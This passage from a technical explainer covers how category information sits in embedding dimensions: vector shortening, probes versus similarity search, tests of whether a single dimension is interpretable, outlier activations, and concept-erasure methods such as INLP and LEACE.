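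Shortening vectors can harm text generation much more. When Takeshita and colleagues removed half the dimensions of the final internal vector in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 85% of its score on a multiple-choice test, but its accuracy on math word problems fell from 76% to about 1%. This is probably because a worked solution requires many correct tokens in a row, so small errors accumulate.

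### Embeddings trained to be shortened

Matryoshka Representation Learning trains an encoder so that the beginning of each vector works as a shorter vector. It applies the training loss at several lengths, such as the first 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768 numbers, and adds up the losses. If the loss is based on dot products, rotating the first 64 coordinates among themselves doesn't change it, but mixing them with later coordinates does. The training therefore distinguishes between blocks of coordinates but not between the coordinates within a block.

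*To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) compares five pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they had Matryoshka training. The ordinary encoders did better in almost every case until about 80% of the dimensions were cut. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka encoders did better by a growing margin. Their early coordinates also varied much more than their later ones, which suggests that the early ones held more of the information. The encoders were small and trained on limited data, so the crossover point may differ for larger ones.

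In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) studied which categories the early coordinates hold. Using shortened vectors from three Matryoshka models, they checked whether a concept's ten nearest neighbours shared its label in a taxonomy. Neighbours shared the label more often when the vectors kept the first coordinates than when they kept the same number of random or final ones, and the difference was greatest for short vectors. Kim and Joe conclude that short prefixes hold broad categories and longer ones add finer distinctions. Their main comparison used the finest categories, so it supports this conclusion less strongly than it supports the general claim that early coordinates are more informative.

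Cutting dimensions from the end of these embeddings keeps the ones that training made useful, while discarding dimensions at random may remove some of them.

### Classification on eight dimensions

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) shortened vectors much further in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*. The encoder gte-Qwen2 produces 3,584 numbers per text, but keeping only the first eight hardly lowered its average score on five classification tasks. With the first two, it scored 76.3, slightly more than E5-large did with all 1,024. Random sets of dimensions gave similar results, so the information was not confined to the first few.

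These encoders receive a task instruction, which may explain much of the result. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same Wikipedia texts with different instructions and estimated how many directions are needed to describe the vectors locally. For gte-Qwen2, the estimate was 22 with classification instructions and 32 with search-query instructions. An instruction to judge sentiment can make sentiment a larger part of the vector, so eight dimensions may not be enough for a category that the instruction doesn't mention. E5-large, which takes no such instructions, lost accuracy steadily as its vectors became shorter.

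Retrieval declined with every encoder, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points at 512 dimensions. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) reports a larger gap between classification and retrieval when each number was also stored less precisely. With 0.01% of the original storage, or 11 bits per text, gte-Qwen2 kept 99.5% of its classification score but only 5.9% of its retrieval score. Eleven bits can distinguish at most 2,048 texts. Four of the five classification tasks have only two possible answers, so in principle one bit per text would be enough for each of those tasks.

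Retrieval also depends on small differences in similarity. If we keep m of d coordinates at random, the cosine between two unrelated vectors typically changes by about √((1 − m/d)/m). Cutting 1,024 coordinates to 512 changes it by about 0.03, and cutting them to 64 changes it by about 0.12. The larger error can easily reorder documents with nearly equal scores.

### Easy to probe but hard to search for

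A probe can give a large weight to the category direction and no weight to the others. Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, so a category affects it only in proportion to its share of the variation among the vectors.

In the earlier example of two round clouds with centres 4 standard deviations apart, a probe on all 300 dimensions tells the clouds apart 98% of the time. If we measure the vectors from the midpoint between the centres, the variance is 2² + 1 = 5 along the category direction and 1 along each of the other 299, so the category direction accounts for 5/304, or 1.6%, of the total. The average cosine between two members of the same cloud is only 0.026 higher than between members of different clouds. If we rank vectors by their cosine with one member, a random member of its own cloud ranks above a random member of the other only about 63% of the time. Rotation changes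 none of these numbers, so the gap between 98% and 63% does not depend on how many coordinates the category is spread across.

#### Sentiment in eleven encoders

*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) measured this gap for positive and negative sentences from movie reviews, using eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026 with up to 4 billion parameters. For each encoder, Moghadasi trained a probe on 4,000 sentences and tested it on 872 others. Moghadasi then used each test sentence as a query and ranked the other test sentences by cosine similarity to it. The ranking score is 100 if all sentences with the query's sentiment come first, and about 50 if the order is random.

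Probe accuracy ranged from 77.4% to 91.3%, but the average cosine was only 0.005 to 0.064 higher for sentences with the same sentiment. A second set of reviews gave similar results. For four encoders, Moghadasi also reports how much of the total variance lies along the sentiment direction:

| Encoder | Share of variance | Probe accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2.4% | 77.4% | 54.8 |
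| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 4.3% | 91.3% | 64.3 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 6.6% | 90.8% | 73.6 |
| E5-large | 6.7% | 89.7% | 72.2 |

In these four encoders, the ranking score follows the share of variance more closely than it follows probe accuracy. The shares are large for a single direction, since the average direction in a 1,024-dimensional space holds only 0.1% of the variance, but they are too small to determine which sentences are most similar. The encoders still capture some sentiment, because a score of 73.6 is well above chance.

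Moghadasi suggests that the cause is training on pairs of texts about the same topic. "This film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" share nearly everything except their sentiment, so such training would do little to separate them.

The remedy is a small network that turns each finished vector into a new one with 128 numbers. Moghadasi trained it on the 4,000 labelled sentences to bring the vectors of sentences with the same sentiment together and push the others apart. Training took seconds on an ordinary processor. The ranking score for Qwen3-Embedding-4B rose from 64.3 to 90.3. In the new vectors, sentiment accounted for 85.5% to 96.7% of the variance.

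The new vectors are much worse for general use. On a standard test of sentence similarity, they correlated with human ratings 38 to 41 points less than the original vectors did. Joining the old and new vectors reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points. Moghadasi did not test simpler methods, such as stretching the original vectors along the probe's direction, so it is unclear whether the extra network is necessary.

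#### Personas in chat models

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, found a similar gap in three chat models that played 30 different characters. They scored how well a probe and a search for similar vectors identified the character from the model's internal vectors, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored 0.97 and the search 0.77. Restricting the search to ten directions taken from the probe raised its score to 0.91, while restricting it to the ten directions with the most variance lowered it to 0.75.

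The last result matters for anyone who shortens vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, because a category they care about may lie in a direction that PCA discards. Low-variance directions can often be removed with little loss of accuracy. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek, 2026), removing 164 of them from a model of images and text reduced its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.1%, while removing 164 random directions reduced it to 89.3%.

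Sun and colleagues found that the same remedy helped little or not at all for sentiment in single sentences, which seems to conflict with Moghadasi's results. But Sun's team used chat models instead of text encoders, five levels of sentiment instead of two, and only 1,000 sentences. The size of the gap evidently depends on the model and the task, so we have to measure it for each category.

### Which method to use

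The choice depends on the category's separation, its share of the variance and the number of labelled examples.

| Kind of category | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Broad topic that accounts for much of the variance | Similarity search, often on vectors cut by half |
| Clear to a probe but a small share of the variance, such as sentiment | A probe, or a search in vectors retrained for that category |
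| Diffuse and strongly separated | A probe on shortened vectors |
| Diffuse and weakly separated | A probe on whole vectors, with many labelled examples |
| Concentrated in a few dimensions | A probe on those dimensions, with no random cuts |
| Many narrow categories or individual documents | Similarity search on whole or moderately shortened vectors |

Similarity search may be the only option when there are few or no labelled examples, but even a small labelled sample helps to check whether the neighbours share the category. Testing the category at several lengths is useful before shortening the vectors in a large collection, because an average score over many tasks can hide the loss of one category.

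## How to judge whether one dimension can be read as a feature

Saying that a dimension "means animals" makes four claims, each of which needs its own test: the dimension has distinctive values for animals, it has ordinary values for nearly everything else, both patterns hold on new data, and the model uses the dimension to process animals.

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to X | Do the items with the most extreme values share X? | The same test on random directions |
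| It responds to little else | What share of the items with high values belong to X? | Items that resemble X but lack it |
| It does so on new data | Does the label predict values in text from another source? | Predictions from an unrelated label |
| The model uses it for X | Does changing it affect the output only where X matters? | The same change to random dimensions |

The fourth claim doesn't apply to static word vectors on their own, because it needs a system that takes them as input.

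### Finding the odd word out

The word intrusion test checks the first claim with human judges. In the version that *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes, a judge sees five words in random order and tries to pick out the one that doesn't belong. Four are the words with the highest values on the dimension. The fifth, the intruder, ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top 10% on some other one. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. If judges do much better than that, the four top words have something visible in common.

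In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), judges found the intruder (the word that doesn't belong with the others) less often for the stored dimensions of word2vec than for new axes computed from the same vectors. Even the new axes were usually interpretable at only one end, so the highest and lowest values need separate tests. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports an average human accuracy of 65% over 56 directions learned by sparse autoencoders.

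Four words are a small sample. A dimension could have four animals at the top and a hundred pieces of furniture just below. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore also drew examples from lower parts of the range, where accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

Judges may also recognize something simpler than the proposed meaning. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran an intruder test on a protein model, with a language model as the judge. The judge was right in 34.3% of trials, while a simple rule that compared only the amino acids highlighted in each example was right in 36.3%. For word vectors, similar rules based on spelling, length or frequency would be worth trying before concluding that a dimension captures meaning.

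### A score that needs no judges

Human tests take a lot of work. To compare two sets of 300-dimensional vectors, *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) needed 600 questions and five participants. Şenel and colleagues replaced the judges with their 110 word lists. For dimension i and a category j with nⱼ words, their interpretability score is

IS⁺ᵢⱼ = 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ

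Here Sⱼ is the set of the category's words, and Vᵢ⁺(λnⱼ) is the set of the λnⱼ words with the highest values on the dimension. The score is the percentage of the category's words in that top group. A second score, IS⁻, does the same for the lowest values. A dimension's overall score is its highest score for any category at either end, and an embedding's score is the average over its dimensions. The strictest setting is λ = 1, and Şenel and colleagues recommend λ = 5.

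With λ = 5, the GloVe vectors scored 12.0% and vectors of random numbers scored 5.1%. A new space with one dimension for each category scored 71.3%, but its dimensions were built from the same words used to calculate the score.

Random vectors score above zero because the method keeps the best of 220 results, one for each category at each end of the dimension. For a category of 91 words, the top group contains 455 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, so it should include about 0.9% of the category by chance, and the best of 220 such results will be higher.

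GloVe's score is low but still more than twice that of random vectors. This doesn't show that its stored axes are special, because related words lie close together in GloVe, so almost any direction will have some related words at its ends. Random vectors have no such clusters, so randomly rotated GloVe vectors would be a fairer baseline.

The score also provides little evidence for the second claim. Dividing it by λ gives the share of the top group that belongs to the category, which averages only 2.4% for GloVe. Even with a perfect score of 100%, four fifths of the top group would come from outside the category.

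### Dimensions that several categories share

The category weights described earlier can show what else a dimension responds to. For each dimension, we can compare its weights for all 110 categories. Şenel and colleagues show three examples:

- Dimension 2 mainly represents the sciences.
- Dimension 45 represents housing, rooms and the sciences.
- Dimension 6 represents many categories weakly.

Dimension 2 is the best candidate for a label, but dimension 45 also carries some information about the sciences. A high value on dimension 45 could belong to a kitchen or to botany. No short label would fit dimension 6.

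A concentrated category can share its dimensions with other categories. Suppose mathematics scores 0.6 on one dimension and 0 on the rest. If chess and music also score 0.6 on that dimension, a high value there doesn't identify a mathematics word. The participation ratio of mathematics's scores across dimensions is 1, the lowest possible, but the participation ratio of that dimension's scores across the three categories is 3.

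Rare categories make this problem worse. Suppose a dimension is high for 90% of a category's 91 words and for 2% of the other words in a vocabulary of 50,000. It is then high for 82 words in the category and 998 words outside it, so only about 8% of the words with high values belong to the category.

### Properties that occur together

A dimension can also seem to represent one property when it actually responds to another that usually occurs with it. This is a problem for property inference, a method that predicts features such as "is a bird" or "can fly" from word vectors. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) argues that accurate predictions are not evidence that the vectors contain those features, though researchers have often treated them as such. The argument is based largely on experiments in *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues,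 2025).

Herasimchyk and colleagues used BERT's input vectors to predict features that people had listed for 541 nouns. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.25, close to the 0.27 obtained by predicting the features from the feature list itself. Both scores are low partly because 67% of the features were listed for only one noun, so a model can't learn them from other nouns.

They then replaced each noun's features with the same number of random ones. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, compared with 0.01 for a table of random numbers. So the vectors seem to hold some of the real information, but the method also finds some structure in meaningless data.

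Another test replaced only the broader categories, so that a raven might become a fruit and a building instead of a bird and an animal. The score fell only to 0.23. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each noun has about 13 features on average and only a few of them are broader categories. Scoring those features separately would be more informative.

The most worrying result comes from a second dataset, in which people rated 534 words on 62 properties such as taste and brightness. The predicted and actual ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. When the researchers replaced each rating with a meaningless number, the difference in length between the word and the property's name, the correlation was still 0.71. They suspect it stayed high because many of these differences were tied.

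A different measure did separate real ratings from nonsense. This was the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the ratings that were also its neighbours in the predictions, which was 56% for the real ratings and 30% for the nonsense ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method captures which words are similar, but not which properties make them similar.

A single dimension that seems to represent flight may only separate birds from other things, so we should check its values for bats, penguins and aircraft.

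### The same dimension on different texts

A label that convincingly describes a dimension on one set of texts can fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) represented each of 624,712 sentences from four sources as a vector of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer. They call these numbers neurons, though they are coordinates of the layer's output rather than units after a nonlinearity.

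Among questions from Quora, those with the highest values on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences on the same coordinate began with dates. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people examined each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of sets chosen at random. A coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four sources. Since patterns were about as common for random directions as for coordinates, a clear pattern among the top examples is not evidence that a coordinate is special.

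Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, so the top examples from different sources come from different regions. Similar sentences also cluster together, so the top examples from any one source tend to resemble one another. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

Some patterns held in all four sources. The researchers divided each source's sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four sources, although chance alone would almost never produce that.

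A better test of a label is to write it using sentences from one source, then ask someone who sees only the label to predict the dimension's values on sentences from another. The sentences should include some with ordinary values as well as some with extreme ones. Some units may be easier to label than others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons tied to predicting a particular next word may be more consistent. In that study, each of these neurons had top examples from at least two kinds of text.

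Language models can run this kind of test on a large scale. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews a project in which GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 XL. These neurons are units after a nonlinearity. A language model then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on each token. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. This tests the first two claims together because a good description must also predict when the neuron is inactive. But a low score could also mean that the description was poor or that the model making the predictions used it badly.

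### Whether the model uses the information

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two problems with using probes to find important neurons. A neuron here is again one coordinate of a layer's output. The study covers 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT.

Researchers often test a ranking of coordinates with the same kind of probe that produced it, so a good result could come from either the ranking or the probe. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on each other's rankings, as well as on reversed and random ones. In some cases, the Gaussian probe did better with the coordinates ranked lowest than the linear probe did with those its own ranking placed highest.

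They also measured each probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels assigned to words. A probe that scores 90% on tense and 80% on random labels has a selectivity of 10 points. A probe can predict random labels only by memorizing each word's label. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate than the linear probe with small sets of coordinates, but it was less selective once the sets grew beyond a certain size, so some of its accuracy came from memorization.

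The second problem is that a model may encode information without using it. Antverg and Belinkov changed coordinates inside the model and recorded which word it then predicted. For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting 50 coordinates to zero caused errors in 1% of predictions, and none of those errors changed only the word's gender. Shifting the same 50 toward the average for the other gender caused errors in 49% of predictions, including 37% of all predictions where only the word's gender changed.

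The shift shows that later layers respond to these coordinates, but it was far larger than the natural difference between genders. It moved the top-ranked coordinate by eight times the gap between the two averages, and lower-ranked ones by smaller multiples. The lack of effect from zeroing is also hard to interpret, because zero may be close to a coordinate's usual value, or the other 718 coordinates may hold the same information.

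The best coordinates for reading an attribute were not always the best for changing it. Ranking coordinates by the difference between averages usually did worse in the probe tests than the other two rankings, but it produced the most effective shifts in most cases.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer models, including Llama 3 8B. The models had to identify which of five personality traits a questionnaire item described. Changing the units most selective for a trait shifted a probe's answer to that trait in up to about 80% of cases, but shifted the model's own answer to it in at most about 50%. Sometimes the model's answer changed to a third trait instead. Each intervention changed about 30% of the units, so the results are weak evidence about any single unit.

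### Large values

A coordinate with very large values may be important to how a model works without representing a category. The most extreme are called massive activations. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), such outliers occur in fixed dimensions, mainly on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical values and largely the same whatever the input. They influence where attention goes, but they can't distinguish categories because they vary so little with the input.

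Massive activations seem to have a function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small transformers a separate, protected channel for their answers, to test whether these outliers arise because one vector serves too many purposes. The models formed the same kind of outlier inside the new channel.

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies a milder kind of outlier dimension in the last layer of eight language models. A dimension counts as an outlier there if its median value is in the top 1% of the layer's values by size. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions, out of several thousand.

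Pythia-12B had 36 outlier dimensions. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while doing the same to 36 random dimensions had almost no effect. With only the outliers left, accuracy was 4.7%, and the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the", compared with 7,504 normally. The outlier dimensions make frequent words more likely, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

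Five of the eight models showed this pattern. Removing the outliers hardly affected the accuracy of OPT-13B or Gemma-9B. It lowered the accuracy of Stable-12B, but that model then predicted fewer distinct tokens instead of more. The same kind of large value can therefore have different effects in different models.

Large values also make variance a poor guide to meaning. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models like this, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the affected layers. The 2015 word intrusion study tested the dimensions with the highest variance first. In such a model, that method would mostly select outliers.

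### Neurons for languages and numbers

Neurons that respond to a particular language are among the best examples of units with a recognizable use. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) studied such neurons, taken as units after a nonlinearity, in an audit of 17 language models. They estimated how much changing each neuron's activity would affect the model's predictions in Chinese and in English, then set the most Chinese-selective neurons to zero.

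In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average surprisal of a Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats per token, but that of an English sentence by only 0.5. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so an increase of 10.7 nats means the probability fell by a factor of about 44,000, while an increase of 0.5 nats means it fell by a factor of about 1.6.

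The example is a single pair of sentences, but in all 17 models, removing Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites several earlier studies that found language-related neurons, and says that deactivating them strongly affects a model's multilingual abilities. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that such neurons help move representations between a space shared by all languages and spaces specific to each one.

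The results were much weaker for English, where removing English-selective neurons had no clear selective effect in 12 of the 17 models. But this difference depended on how Wu and colleagues chose the neurons. In nine of the models, they instead removed the neurons whose activity differed most between the two languages, and the effect was significant in seven for each language. A neuron can be very active in a language without having much effect on the model's predictions. The safest conclusion is that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than another.

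The choice of neurons also affected the audit's results for numbers. When it selected neurons by their linear correlation with a number, the audit found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. When it allowed for curved relationships, it also found neurons that respond most to a number in the middle of the range. One such neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is most active near 18 and responds almost identically to digits and spelled-out words. It therefore passes a demanding test on new data, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it.

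Neurons for single concepts such as Paris were less reliable on new data. In one representative model, the most selective neurons separated sentences about a concept from others by about 6 standard deviations in the data used to choose them, but by only about 2 in new data. For two equally common groups with normally distributed values, accuracy would drop from 99.9% to 84%. Some decline is inevitable when we pick the best of so many neurons. Among 100,000 neurons with no relation to a concept, the best one's average values for sentences about the concept and for other sentences would typically differ by more than 4 standard errors by chance.

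Fixing the activity of one of these neurons made the model's text worse without introducing the concept, while adding a direction that involved many coordinates introduced it. So a neuron that detects a concept well may be a poor way to control it.

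## Removing a category from vectors

To remove a category, we change the vectors so that they no longer separate its members from other items, and try to leave everything else intact. In the four-dimensional example, zeroing one dimension fully removed the concentrated category's shift but not the other category's, while subtracting along the category direction worked for both. Even then, a nonlinear classifier can often find the members.

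### Zeroing and projection

The simplest edit sets a chosen group S of dimensions to zero:

x′ᵢ = 0 if i is in S, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

Projecting out a direction u of length 1 measures the vector along u and subtracts that much of it:

x′ = x − (u · x)u

Projecting out a subspace does the same for k perpendicular directions:

x′ = x − (u₁ · x)u₁ − … − (uₖ · x)uₖ

Zeroing k dimensions projects out the subspace spanned by those k stored axes, so the three edits differ only in which directions they remove. If the coordinates don't average to zero, we should subtract the average vector before the edit and add it back afterward. Otherwise the edit moves every vector away from its usual range.

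Suppose a category direction is spread evenly over 300 dimensions, so that each holds 1/300 of its squared length. Removing any one direction also removes, on average, 1/300 of the squared length of a randomly chosen, unrelated direction.

| Edit | Share of the category direction removed | Average share of an unrelated direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero 10 dimensions | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Zero 150 dimensions | 50% | 50% |
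| Project out the category direction | 100% | 0.3% |
| Project out 35 directions that include it | 100% | 11.7% |

Zeroing more dimensions damages everything else in the vector as fast as it removes the category. It also removes less of the category than the percentages suggest. In the earlier example of two round clouds with centres 4 standard deviations apart, zeroing ten dimensions lowers the best linear probe's accuracy only from 97.7% to 97.5%, while projecting out the category direction lowers it to 50%, which is chance.

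#### A concentrated category

Zeroing looks more promising if two dimensions hold 80% of the direction's squared length. The direction then has entries of about 0.63 on each of those two dimensions and 0.026 on each of the other 298, and its participation ratio is about 3.

Zeroing the two large dimensions leaves 20% of the squared distance between the centres, which is 45% of the distance itself. Centres that were 4 standard deviations apart are still 1.8 apart, and a linear probe is right 81% of the time. Raising the removed share of the squared distance from 80% to 90% would take another 149 dimensions, because the rest is spread thinly.

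Zeroing the two dimensions removes, on average, only 0.7% of an unrelated direction's squared length. But it can do much more damage to another category that uses the same two dimensions. Suppose a second category's direction has entries of 0.63 and −0.63 in those dimensions and is perpendicular to the first category's direction. Zeroing removes 80% of the second direction's squared length, while projecting out the first direction leaves the second unchanged. We therefore need to know what else a dimension encodes before zeroing it.

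### Enough to read but not enough to remove

A set of dimensions is sufficient for a category if a probe can read the category from those dimensions alone, and exclusive if a probe can't read it from the remaining ones. A set can be sufficient without being exclusive, as in the earlier example of a hundred coordinates with identical copies. Removing a category therefore requires eliminating every copy of it.

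The best-known example is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates its internal state as it goes. The network had 4,096 units and was trained to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found one unit whose value separated positive from negative reviews. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB movie reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network generated mostly positive or negative reviews, so it uses the unit when generating text.

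Radford and colleagues concluded that this single number represents almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Their accuracy figures show that the unit is nearly sufficient for classifying sentiment, but not that other units lack the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether they do in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers with and without the unit.

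| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron alone | All other units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.8% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Customer reviews | 91.4% | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| IMDB | 92.3% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The sentiment neuron alone is almost enough to read sentiment, but on all four datasets a classifier using all the other units was more accurate. On the Stanford sentences, even 100 units chosen at random usually did better than the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest then removed units in order of their weight in the classifier, starting with the largest. Accuracy fell to the level of the sentiment neuron only after they had removed nearly 4,000 units, leaving about 100.

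Retraining the classifier after deleting the sentiment neuron matters because the original classifier gives that neuron a large weight. Without retraining, accuracy would probably drop a lot. That drop would show that the original classifier relied on the neuron, but the other units would still contain the information.

In later models, it is more natural to remove a direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of language models and tasks, and that changing the vectors along that direction affects what the models do.

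### Gender in word vectors

Researchers have studied removal most closely for gender, because word vectors absorb stereotypes from the text they learn from. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. It took the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and used their strongest principal component as the gender direction g. Every word that should be neutral then got a new vector:

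w′ = (w − (g · w)g) / |w − (g · w)g|

The division restores the vector's length to 1. Words such as "mother" kept their gender component. Another step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" would be equally close to both.

People also judged analogies generated from the vectors. Most judges called 19% of the top 150 analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the edited ones gave "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points.

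The scores probably changed so little because the edit was small. The average absolute cosine between the vectors for 327 occupation words and the gender direction was 0.08. Removing that direction therefore took away about 1% of a typical vector's squared length and left the rest unchanged, including any information about gender in other directions.

#### Recovering gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained after the edit. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on the edited vectors of 1,000 words predicted the associations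 of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

Removing gender from the vectors hardly changes how similar neutral words are to one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

The clusters also suggest that the centres of the two groups were still far apart. The direction found from word pairs such as "she" and "he" may differ from the direction between stereotypically female and male words. If so, removing the first direction leaves a difference between the groups.

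Gonen and Goldberg also tested GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate most gender information in the last coordinate so that users could leave it out. Their classifier still recovered the associations with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for ordinary GloVe vectors, so the other coordinates apparently still contained gender information.

### Repeated projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used classifiers instead of word pairs to find the directions. Its method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender and projects out the directions the classifier uses. It then trains a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeats until no linear classifier predicts gender better than guessing.

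On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds of removal lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

But the number of rounds can exceed the number of directions the category needs. A classifier's direction can differ from the direction between the two groups' averages, and projecting it out then leaves part of the difference between the averages for later rounds to remove. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages that differ by (4, 0) in two dimensions. Within each group, both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The best linear classifier uses the direction (2, −1), because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. It is right 99% of the time.

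Projecting out (2, −1) changes the difference between the averages from (4, 0) to (0.8, 1.6), and a new classifier is still right 78% of the time. Projecting out (4, 0) instead makes the averages equal in one step.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches for removing gender. A single projection along the difference between the means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had failed. According to the paper, INLP is unlikely to remove subtler forms of bias.

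### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit that blocks linear classifiers. LEACE stands for "least-squares concept erasure", and its edit is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the vectors so that they have the same variance in every direction, and W⁺ reverses that step. P keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along directions correlated with the category.

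For a category with two values, the formula becomes simpler. If δ is the difference between the two group means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors, then

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a single number that measures x along the direction the best linear classifier would use. To remove the category, LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ, which points in a different direction from the classifier's.

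In the two-dimensional example, LEACE moves a vector at (a, b), measured from the overall mean, to (b/2, b). Plain projection along δ moves it to (0, b). Both edits make the group means equal, but LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second within each group. The average squared change is 4.75 with LEACE and 5 with plain projection. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that LEACE reduces to plain projection along the mean difference when the vectors have a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.

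Because every vector moves only along δ, a two-valued category needs a single direction, whether δ is nonzero in one coordinate or all 300. A category with k values needs at most k − 1 directions, because the differences between k means span at most k − 1 dimensions.

#### Why equal means block linear classifiers

*LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same mean. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so if the means are equal, the average output is the same for every group. Standard training losses are convex, so the average loss over varied outputs is never lower than the loss at their average. The classifier therefore can't do better than giving every item that average output.

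### Limits of the guarantee

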